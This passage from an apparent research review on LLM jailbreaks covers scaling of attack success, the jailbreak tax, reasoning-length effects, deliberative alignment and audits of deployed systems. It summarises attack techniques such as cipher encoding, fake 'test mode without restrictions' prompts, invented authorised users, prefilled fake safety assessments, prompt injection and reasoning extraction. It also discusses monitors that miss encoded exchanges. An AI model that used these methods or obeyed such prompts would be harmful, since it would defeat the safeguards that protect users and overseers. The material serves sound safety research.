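| 60% (no change) | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 70% | 17% | 31% | 49% |
| 80% | 8% | 31% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 91% |

An attacker who upgraded at the same pace as the models would continue to succeed 31% of the time. A developer who tested each new model with the original attacker would see the attack success rate fall from 31% to 2%, and might conclude that jailbreaks were nearly solved. A product that kept using the original model would become steadily easier to attack as attackers improved.

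Stronger safety training can break this stalemate by lowering the constant −0.79 in the formula. If a developer reduced it to −3, an equally capable attacker would succeed about 5% of the time at every score in the table. Panfilov and colleagues found a shift in this direction for Llama 3 models, which were harder to jailbreak than Qwen2.5 models at the same capability gap.

They also used the formula to forecast how well human testers would do against future models, assuming the testers score 89.8% on the exam. It predicts that they would succeed 31% of the time against a model with the same score, 11% against one that scores 95%, and less than 1% against one that scores 99%. Near the top of the scale, a difference of a few exam questions can change the forecast a lot. The forecast also treats human ability as fixed, although people learn from one attack to the next and can use AI models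 to help them.

The exam score only approximates attacking ability. A fairly weak model trained specifically to write jailbreaks could do better than its score suggests, as could a model using a better attack method. The most effective of the four methods worked across wider gaps than the others. The formula describes how attacks worked on existing models, and a new technique could change its constants.

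### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbreak may get past a model's refusals but leave it so confused that its answers are wrong. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / normal accuracy)

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses under a jailbreak. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% with a jailbreak, the tax is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. Earlier studies found taxes from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack, but they mostly used weaker models.

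Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much accuracy Claude models, made by their employer Anthropic, lose when jailbroken (the jailbreak tax). They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science tests. The models had no reason to refuse these questions, so any lost accuracy came from handling the jailbreak. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

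Averaged over all the jailbreaks and tests, the tax fell from 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting. These are the results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with a jailbreak | Jailbreak tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
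| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

Extra thinking accounts for some of the improvement. Without it, the average tax for Opus 4.6 across the five tests was about 11%, so most of the drop from 33.1% came from differences between the models.

Stronger models handled the jailbreaks better partly because they could read inputs that weaker models couldn't. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used a cipher. In answers from three of the models, decoding success correlated with accuracy at 0.79, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but lowered that of all the stronger models much less.

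The tax was usually larger on questions that required more reasoning. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the test that required the least reasoning. In a preliminary experiment, nine of the jailbreaks cut the scores of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40% on longer tasks that involved using tools and delegating work. The tax may therefore remain an obstacle for someone who wants a model to carry out a whole project.

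The tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, so it can rise even when the jailbroken model becomes more useful. On one of the five tests, extra thinking raised Opus 4.6's accuracy with a jailbreak from 63% to 73%, but the tax also rose, from 17% to 25%, because normal accuracy rose even more. Jailbroken accuracy is therefore a better measure of danger than the tax.

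### Likelihood and harm

The jailbreak tax helps to show how much harm a successful jailbreak could do, but not how likely a jailbreak is to succeed. A model could have a tax of zero and still be very hard to jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues measured the tax separately from whether the jailbreaks could get past safeguards, and most of those jailbreaks couldn't get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

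Suppose attackers get past Haiku 4.5's refusals 30% of the time and those of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking 10% of the time (both rates are invented). If their questions were as hard as those in GPQA Diamond, 100 attempts would produce about 12 correct answers from Haiku (30 × 0.391) and about 9 from Opus (10 × 0.873). Attackers would succeed in jailbreaking Opus only a third as often, but would get only about a quarter fewer correct answers from it. Opus may also correctly answer dangerous questions that Haiku never would.

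This calculation assumes that the tax is the same for harmful requests as for the harmless questions in the tests. Zhu and colleagues make that assumption too, and they studied only one family of models. They conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse.

The tax can't be used to choose between the three accounts, because the models had nothing to refuse. But the decoding results do show where the accounts differ. A model that can't decode a request can't give useful help with it, whatever its safety training. Once it can, there is some hope under the perception account that it will also recognise the harm and refuse, while under the policy account it may answer anyway.

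GPT-4's mixed responses to encoded requests in 2023 gave some support to both possibilities. Researchers could find out which effect grows with capability by giving encoded harmful requests to increasingly capable models and recording decoding, recognition and refusal separately. If recognition and refusal both catch up with decoding, greater capability will close the gap. If recognition catches up but refusal doesn't, developers will need to extend refusal training to each new kind of input their models learn to read.

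## Experiments with longer reasoning

A model that reasons before it replies has time to decode a disguised request, weigh conflicting aims and override a habit. Researchers can also vary how long a model reasons without changing its weights, which avoids much of the problem of separating the effects of size, capability and training in scaling studies.

If jailbreaks are failures of perception, extra reasoning should help most when the harm is hidden. If they are failures of policy, it should help as long as the model reaches a verdict on the request and that verdict leads to a refusal, as the decision line did in Ma and colleagues' models. If they are failures of values, the model gives too little weight to avoiding harm and may reach the same answer even with more reasoning.

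In the toy formula, if reasoning raises the perceived harm (s) of a disguised request from 0.2 to 0.8, refusals rise from 27% to 99%. As before, better perception helps much less if the jailbreak worked through a strong pull towards complying. And if reasoning leads the model to interpret a plainly harmful request as innocent, lowering s from 0.95 to 0.3, refusals fall from 99.8% to 50%.

### Giving o1 more time

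*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, lengthened the models' reasoning by requesting more effort, as one might for a hard maths problem. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and told the models nothing about the kind of attack.

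Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. Some attacks filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour, and others used a second language model that learned from its failures over up to 25 attempts. In another task, the model answered questions using a web page that contained planted instructions.

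With the attacker's effort held fixed, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In most settings, the planted instructions stopped working altogether. At very low effort, the multiply-by-seven attack sometimes failed because the model didn't reason enough to follow the instruction. A little more reasoning made the attack work, and much more made it fail again. Vulnerability similarly peaked at intermediate model sizes.

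These tasks mainly test whether a model sticks to a clear instruction when someone else contradicts it, which is closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking. The researchers also tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 harmful requests. They measured robustness by scoring the worst tenth of the replies to each request, and it rose almost steadily as the model reasoned for longer.

Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level and tried these attacks at the other levels.

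| Reasoning level | Success rate of attacks found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

More reasoning made the testers' work harder but didn't stop them. The gains were uneven, but with only 20 attacks per level, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

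### Exceptions and ambiguous rules

Extra reasoning didn't seem to help when the researchers put harmful requests into the past tense and added many examples of compliance. That attack worked up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the same requests in their original form. Reasoning also didn't help much against an attacking model that could rewrite the request freely. The attacking model usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

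Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguous rules. In one of their examples, the target model was asked how people used to plagiarise without getting caught, and it described copying and paraphrasing in general terms. The automated grader counted this as a failure, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in it. The attacking model often removed any sign of bad intent from the request, while the grader compared the answer with the original harmful version. The target model may therefore have followed its rules by answering a harmless question.

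That explanation fits the examples, but the researchers don't report how many of the successful answers were harmless. Karne later found with Gemma that softer wording can make a request ambiguous without making the answer safe, which is a reason for caution.

OpenAI later treated part of this problem as a fault in its own training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two prompts that asked its o3 model for the same information, one of them with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused that one and fully answered the other, because it relied too heavily on the user's apparent intent. More time to reason can't correct this fault if the model has been trained to consider the wrong thing. The paper proposes judging the safety of the answer instead, and letting the model give general guidance without operational details where a full answer would be dangerous.

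Other exceptions are unrelated to ambiguity. One attack persuaded the models to reason less, and worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. At all but the lowest effort setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. Raising average effort can therefore improve robustness even though the longest individual chains of thought are often the least safe.

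### Training models to reason about safety rules

OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason about safety, in addition to giving them more time to think. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which teaches the company's o-series models the text of its safety rules and how to apply them. OpenAI argued that earlier models failed partly because they had to answer at once and partly because they had to infer the rules from labelled examples.

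The training has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show it prompts together with the relevant safety rules, and collect its reasoning and replies. A second model that can see the rules filters out poor examples.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules itself.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a reward model that can also see the rules.

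In OpenAI's main example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payments and tells the model to answer without printing the decoded message. The model decodes the request, identifies the attempt to trick it, checks the rules it has learned and refuses. This response depends on perception, the weighing of aims and the link to refusal, so the method could repair a fault in any of the three. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. A general increase in caution wouldn't produce both results.

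*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning makes a model use knowledge that it can leave unused when it only imitates refusals. But Millière maintains that reasoning models haven't solved the underlying problem, and later work on open models suggests that old behaviour can persist after this kind of training.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used reasoning models to write safety examples for six smaller models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave harmful answers. The researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful request, and for many of the requests that had produced a harmful answer, most of the eight replies were safe.

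This inconsistency helps an attacker who can try again. If a model answers safely 60% of the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.6⁵).

The harmful replies also left the model's hidden states closer to those of the same model before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore picked, from the eight replies, the one whose final hidden state least resembled the old model's. Attack success fell by an average of 28% to 35% across three test sets, while choosing at random made almost no difference. The method also cut scores on a maths test by about 8% and on a general knowledge test by 11%. The results fit the policy account, since the new habit of reasoning about safety appears to only sometimes displace the old habit of answering. They don't show whether OpenAI's much larger models have the same weakness.

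### When thinking makes jailbreaks easier

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) found that nearly all of the nine models tested were easier to jailbreak when they reasoned first. The best evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which let users switch thinking on or off without changing the model. The table shows the success rate of one automated attack, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts. For the last column, Yang started the model's reasoning with text that committed it to checking the request and refusing if it was unsafe.

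| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, with safety opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 82.9% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 91.9% | 98.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 49.2% | 70.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.9% | 40.2% | 0.0% |

The added opening barely protected the smallest model against this attack but stopped the attack completely on the largest. It raised the share of samples with an explicit safety check in their reasoning from under 0.5% to between 35% and 69%, depending on the group of models. The larger models could evidently protect themselves by reasoning about safety, but they rarely did so without the opening. Yang tested only harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the opening also made the models refuse harmless ones.

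Some of Yang's other evidence is weaker. The largest increases, such as a rise from 3% to 86% for one attack, come from comparing DeepSeek's reasoning models with separate models that don't reason and were also trained differently. Another problem is that an example in the instructions for the automated judges treats a model's reasoning as part of its answer. If the judges were given the reasoning in the real tests, they may have counted some replies as harmful because of what the model considered before answering.

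Yang also reports that about 80% of harmful responses contained refusal wording, and concludes that the models usually knew the requests were harmful. But the phrases counted as refusal wording include "never" and "is not", which could appear in almost any long answer. The reasoning that Mao and colleagues examined is better evidence of recognition, because the models acknowledged a specific risk before complying.

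Harmful answers followed longer reasoning, but the length may not have caused the harm. A model that is going to refuse can stop early, while one that is going to comply may go on to plan its answer. *RAPO* (2026) measured how much of the reasoning was about safety. On one set of attacks, the share was 27.9% before refusals and 15.7% before successful jailbreaks. It also fell as attacks became more complex. This too is a correlation, and may arise because a model that is about to refuse has more reason to discuss safety.

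*AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a study from Anthropic, Oxford and Stanford which found that long stretches of harmless reasoning can weaken a model's safeguards.

Training on harmless reasoning tasks can cause a related problem. *Self-Jailbreaking* attributes models' excuses for complying with harmful requests to training in maths or code, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*. The abstract also reports that including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training was enough to keep the models safe. This suggests that a model trained to solve whatever problem it receives may treat a harmful request as another problem to solve, and that reasoning isn't harmful in itself.

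### Attackers who can read the reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues judged the models by their final answers. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also considered attackers who can read the reasoning, which is visible in open models and some commercial ones. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its budget, they made it answer immediately. If it stopped reasoning early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

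When only final answers were counted, longer reasoning helped the models follow explicit instructions. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the smallest reasoning budget and 75% with the largest. Its success at keeping a secret key rose from around 60% to 80%. But the models' refusal rates for plain harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B's stayed at about 70%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to help. Another possibility is that the models had no clear rule to reason about. In the other two tasks, the prompt stated what the models should do, but with harmful requests they had to rely on what they had learned in safety training.

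The researchers then counted a failure whenever the forbidden material appeared in the reasoning, even if the final answer was safe. By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less secure on every task. One 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%, and resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

A short calculation explains the direction of this result. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing forbidden material, whatever came before it, then over L tokens:

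chance of at least one leak ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p were 0.01%, a value invented for illustration, the chance of a leak would be at least about 1% after 100 tokens, 10% after 1,000 and 80% after 16,000. Even if p isn't constant, the chance can't fall as more tokens become visible, because a leak in the first 100 tokens is still there after 16,000. Some decline is therefore very likely under this measure, and the experiments mainly show how large it is.

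How much these leaks matter depends on what the attacker wants. Someone seeking dangerous instructions can copy them from the reasoning even if the model finally refuses. Someone who plants a command in a document usually needs the model to carry it out, so a model that only mentions the command in its reasoning does little harm, unless it can use tools while it reasons. In a simulation of tool use during reasoning, one model's resistance to unsafe tool calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

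Hiding the reasoning removes the easiest way to exploit it, but attackers can sometimes still extract it. In a competition that Wu and colleagues describe, participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, lists resistance to reasoning extraction as one of its measures of progress.

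### Does reasoning mainly help models that are already robust?

Extra reasoning also did little to protect o1 when the attacker altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that attacks on a version of o1 that can read images succeeded 39% of the time with the most reasoning shown, down from 46%. Ambiguous rules can't explain this, because the task was to identify the object in a picture.

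McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computing power when answering helps more if the attacked input resembles what the model saw in training. Under this hypothesis, more reasoning doesn't help when an attack garbles the input so badly that the model can't follow instructions about it, because the model has no reliable information to reason from. Adversarial training should make later reasoning more useful, so models that start out robust would gain the most.

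They tested this on three related image-reading models with no, light and heavy adversarial training. An attacker with access to the weights adjusted an image until the model gave a wrong answer the attacker had chosen, such as calling a football a cube. They then added an instruction to trust an accurate written description over the picture, and repeated the description up to five times. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed when it could change each pixel's colour values by up to a quarter of their range.

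| Adversarial training | No instruction | Description given five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The robust model gained far more, in steps and in proportion. When the researchers limited the attacker to smaller changes, the lightly trained model also gained more, from 18.8 steps to 27.2. The hypothesis predicts this because smaller changes keep the image closer to the training data. However, repeating a description uses more computing power, as reasoning does, but isn't the same as reasoning.

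In a second test, the models actually reasoned step by step about 200 images that other researchers had altered in advance. This raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% in the model without adversarial training, from 56% to 65.5% in the lightly trained one and from 62% to 73% in the heavily trained one. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, using a strict 1% threshold. The first gain would have passed the more common 5% threshold, so this test shows at most a difference in degree between the models. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained only 0.5 and 5 percentage points, which suggests that size doesn't explain the larger gains in the adversarially trained models.

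In a third test, the researchers let a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters think for thousands of tokens about each image. The model became significantly more robust only after they adversarially trained the part that reads images.

These experiments measure mistakes about images, so they are most relevant to the perception account. Applied to jailbreaks, the hypothesis would explain why reasoning can stop a jailbreak written in a code the model can read, but not one that scrambles the model's representation of the request. It is less helpful for explaining why models comply with requests they understand.

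### Task, attacker access and prior training

The results look less contradictory when separated by task. Reasoning helped o1 and the open models in similar ways when they were following explicit instructions. But on harmful requests, o1 improved against known jailbreaks, Wu and colleagues' models stayed about the same, and the Qwen3 models mostly got worse. Wu and colleagues lengthened the reasoning of models answering plain requests, whereas Yang switched thinking on during attacks, so their results don't conflict directly.

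Prior training is the most plausible reason for the difference between o1 and Qwen3. OpenAI had taught its models to use their reasoning to apply safety rules, while Yang's models rarely checked for safety until the added opening made them. Nobody has tested this explanation properly. Researchers would need to train copies of one model with and without safety reasoning, then expose both to the same attacks at several reasoning lengths.

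Newer evidence supports the idea that reasoning can correct failures of perception. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on harmful requests that the models had to piece together from separate parts of a prompt. With the shortest prompts, the larger model responded safely 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. Across prompts of different lengths, the figures were 27%, 65% and 80%. Reasoning helped most when the request was hardest to reconstruct, as the perception account predicts, but the model still gave some unsafe replies at high effort.

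*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several messages and also found incomplete protection. Most held up better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

The effect of longer reasoning is harder to determine for the latest commercial models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company had also introduced new safety training, so the improvement can't be attributed to reasoning. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it runs all its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most use happens at those settings. Those results are informative about ordinary use, but they can't show whether selecting more reasoning makes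 the model safer.

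## Audits and incidents in deployed systems

Outside testers of a commercial product usually see only its final replies, so they often can't tell whether the model or a safeguard classifier refused. Audits are therefore better evidence of how hard products are to jailbreak than of why jailbreaks work.

### How long experts take to break a system

The UK government's AI Security Institute times how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarizes two years of this work. The testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the jailbreak tax was small.

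The time needed to break some systems had risen sharply. The institute compared two systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Part of the gap arose because the testers broke the first system with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes leave out the time someone else had spent inventing it. For the second system, they had to develop a new attack themselves. Requiring a new attack is still a real improvement, because most would-be attackers can copy a public jailbreak but can't invent one.

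In a talk the same month, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Attack times also varied across recent models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends on the skill and luck of one team.

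The comparison within one model is the most useful of these for explaining jailbreaks, because the model's size and general ability were the same in both tests and can't explain why one took about 30 times as long. Davies credits targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training for a narrow set of dangerous requests. The institute adds that some subjects are easier to defend because they have fewer harmless uses, so a developer can block more requests without annoying many customers.

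### How much capability explains

The institute also checked whether more capable models were harder to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with the average success rate of attacks collected in a public competition. Capability explained little of the variation in robustness, with an R² of 0.097.

R² measures how much better the predictions become when they use capability:

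R² = 1 − (squared errors when predicting from capability / squared errors when always guessing the average)

R² would be 1 if capability predicted every model's robustness perfectly and 0 if it didn't help at all. An R² of 0.097 means that predicting from capability instead of guessing the average removes 9.7% of the squared error. The typical error shrinks by only about 5%, because the square root of 0.903 is 0.95. If guessing the average were typically wrong by 20 percentage points, predicting from capability would typically be wrong by about 19.

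Davies says that the more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, and a low R² is compatible with that. R² measures how closely the models follow the trend, not how steep the trend is, and large differences in safeguards can hide a modest benefit from capability. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the clearer trend that Panfilov and colleagues found using automated attackers.

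A model's capability can also make the system as a whole less safe. The institute warns that an attacker and a capable model might converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't understand. This is also mismatched generalization, but here the monitor, rather than the model's refusal training, lags behind the model's capabilities.

Since then, attacks have come to need less expert time. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The seven-hour figure describes what one team could do with its 2025 methods, and Davies expected attacks to keep getting more sophisticated as defences improved.

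### The cost of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures robustness in dollars. For the July 2026 audit, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

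The attacks were attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Each attack was first tested on eight harmful requests per subject. Those that worked on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that passed that stage were tested on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one subject. An attack worked on a request only if three automated graders agreed that the reply complied, addressed the request and contained enough harmful detail.

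| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal in at least one subject, compared with 77% of those the expert designed. The expert mostly chose better combinations of the same techniques. Grok was also weak in the same subjects under both methods, which suggests that the expert exploited existing gaps more quickly but didn't open new ones.

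The cost estimate multiplies the price of one attempt, the number of attempts spent on each attack, and the number of attacks an attacker must go through before finding a universal one. It assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and discards weak attacks after a short test. The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions. For cyber requests to Gemini, it is $581 with the short test and about $6,200 without it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts Grok's cost for cyber at $24, while the main estimate in the technical report is $206. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar estimates, because it stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

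The figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower limit. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, the true share of working attacks could be as high as 0.3%, because a share of 0.3% would produce 1,000 failures in a row about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). At that share, an attacker would need to try about 333 attacks, on average, to find one that works. Timm and colleagues convert this kind of limit into a dollar amount. Every combination of model and subject with no universal jailbreak gets the same figure, so readers can't tell from it which of the two strongest models is harder to break.

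The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which attacked both models with 7,826 harmful requests, suggests that this omission matters. The models resisted most of the attacks and almost all fixed disguises, but adaptive attacks caused most of the failures. FAR.AI's clean result for Fable 5 therefore doesn't contradict the institute's record of breaking everything it tests, since the institute's experts can adapt their attacks and had hours to do so.

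### A model that refuses every plain request

FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, two months earlier. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request made openly, but that three attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every subject.

In one attack, the team pretended that the model was in a test mode without restrictions. The prompt had circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked on the new one unchanged. In another, the team invented a user with special authorization. In the last, they wrote the beginning of the model's reply, including a fake assessment that the request was safe. The team estimated that the attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work.

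The model's perfect score on plain requests was therefore almost useless for predicting how it would behave under attack. The policy account predicts this for a habit that covers only familiar prompts, but the attacks also fit other explanations. The invented user might have misled the model about who was speaking, and the fake assessment resembles the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues used to cause role confusion. Struppek and colleagues measured only replies, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

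DeepSeek also can't fully repair the failure after release. It can change the version it hosts, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the vulnerable version.

### Why the same model resists in one subject and fails in another

FAR.AI's results for Grok and Gemini show the same unevenness Davies described. Timm and colleagues also recorded how often the companies' systems blocked a plain harmful request before the model generated anything. The table combines their two sets of requests.

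| Subject | Gemini: cost of a universal jailbreak | Gemini: plain requests blocked early | Grok: cost of a universal jailbreak | Grok: plain requests blocked early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | none found | 99% | none found | 82% |
| Chemical | $307 | 1% | $102 | 39% |
| Radiological or nuclear | $393 | 0% | $136 | 6% |
| Explosives | $316 | 0% | $164 | 0% |
| Cyber | $581 | 0% | $206 | 0% |

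Biology was the only subject in which the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model, and the only one in which both models blocked most requests early. Dedicated work on biology explains this pattern better than a general improvement in the models' judgment, which would probably have affected other subjects too. The difference between Grok versions also supports this explanation. The expert-designed attacks included 10 universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

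Grok's system blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was its cheapest subject to break, so early blocking doesn't fully explain how much a subject costs to break. Some attacks probably got past whatever was blocking the plain requests.

The graders may also have made biology look safer than it was. Timm and colleagues checked the graders against human labels and found that they had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, even an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, too low to count as universal. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the graders also missed 27% of the successes on explosives and the team still found many universal jailbreaks there. The improvement from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 is less open to this objection, since the same graders judged both.

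### What safeguard classifiers hide

A classifier could produce the results in such a table even if the model treated every subject alike, so the results don't by themselves show that the model gives more weight to biological weapons than to explosives.

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to help with 80% of harmful requests on both biology and explosives. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful biology exchanges and none of those on explosives. The attack succeeds 4% of the time on biology (0.80 × 0.05) and 80% of the time on explosives. An auditor would see the attack succeed 20 times as often on explosives, although the model itself behaved the same way on both subjects.

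In FAR.AI's tests without a jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's system blocked 100% of harmful requests in all five subjects before the model could answer. The tests therefore don't show whether the model itself would have refused. The results would look the same whether it had excellent values, a shallow habit of refusing, or neither.

FAR.AI also asked each model whether the plain requests were harmful. Nearly all the answers were yes, but Timm and colleagues counted a blocked question as a yes. Fable 5's perfect score may therefore include few of the model's own judgments. Gemini's results are more informative because its system blocked almost no plain requests outside biology. Gemini could probably recognise the harm in the requests it later helped with, but asking it separately doesn't show what it recognised while under attack.

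Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with a fairly vulnerable model inside a well-defended system. The model refused only 59% of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks. Yet FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreak for it, and its system blocked 88% of plain cyber requests early. OpenAI may have chosen harder attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set, and OpenAI attributes the rise to new work on the model itself rather than on the classifiers around it.

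Auditing is also harder because the answer may come from the older model that takes over when Fable's classifiers block a request. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, every successful attack ran on that fallback model. An auditor who attributed those answers to Fable 5.1 would be studying the wrong model.

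The classifiers aren't always independent of the model either. According to SC Media, the first stage of Fable 5's safeguards screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and the second uses a separate classifier. If the first stage catches a jailbreak, the model's hidden states must contain something that distinguishes the jailbreak from ordinary use, much as in the probe studies. The system can then act on information that the model failed to use in deciding whether to refuse. An outside tester sees only the block and can't tell which stage produced it.

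Developers could settle some of these questions by running the same attacks with the classifiers switched off. A natural place to start is comparing Fable 5 with the less restricted Mythos 5. The results would show how often the model refuses without the classifiers' help. Finding out whether it refuses because of its values or out of habit would take other kinds of experiment, which researchers have mostly run on open models.

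### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026, two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went off the market for more than two weeks because of a disputed jailbreak. Anthropic had released both on June 9. Within days, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

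A report by researchers at Amazon had much larger consequences. Fable 5 refused a request to review code for security flaws, but not a request to fix the code. With the right prompting, it identified several flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on both models on June 12. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

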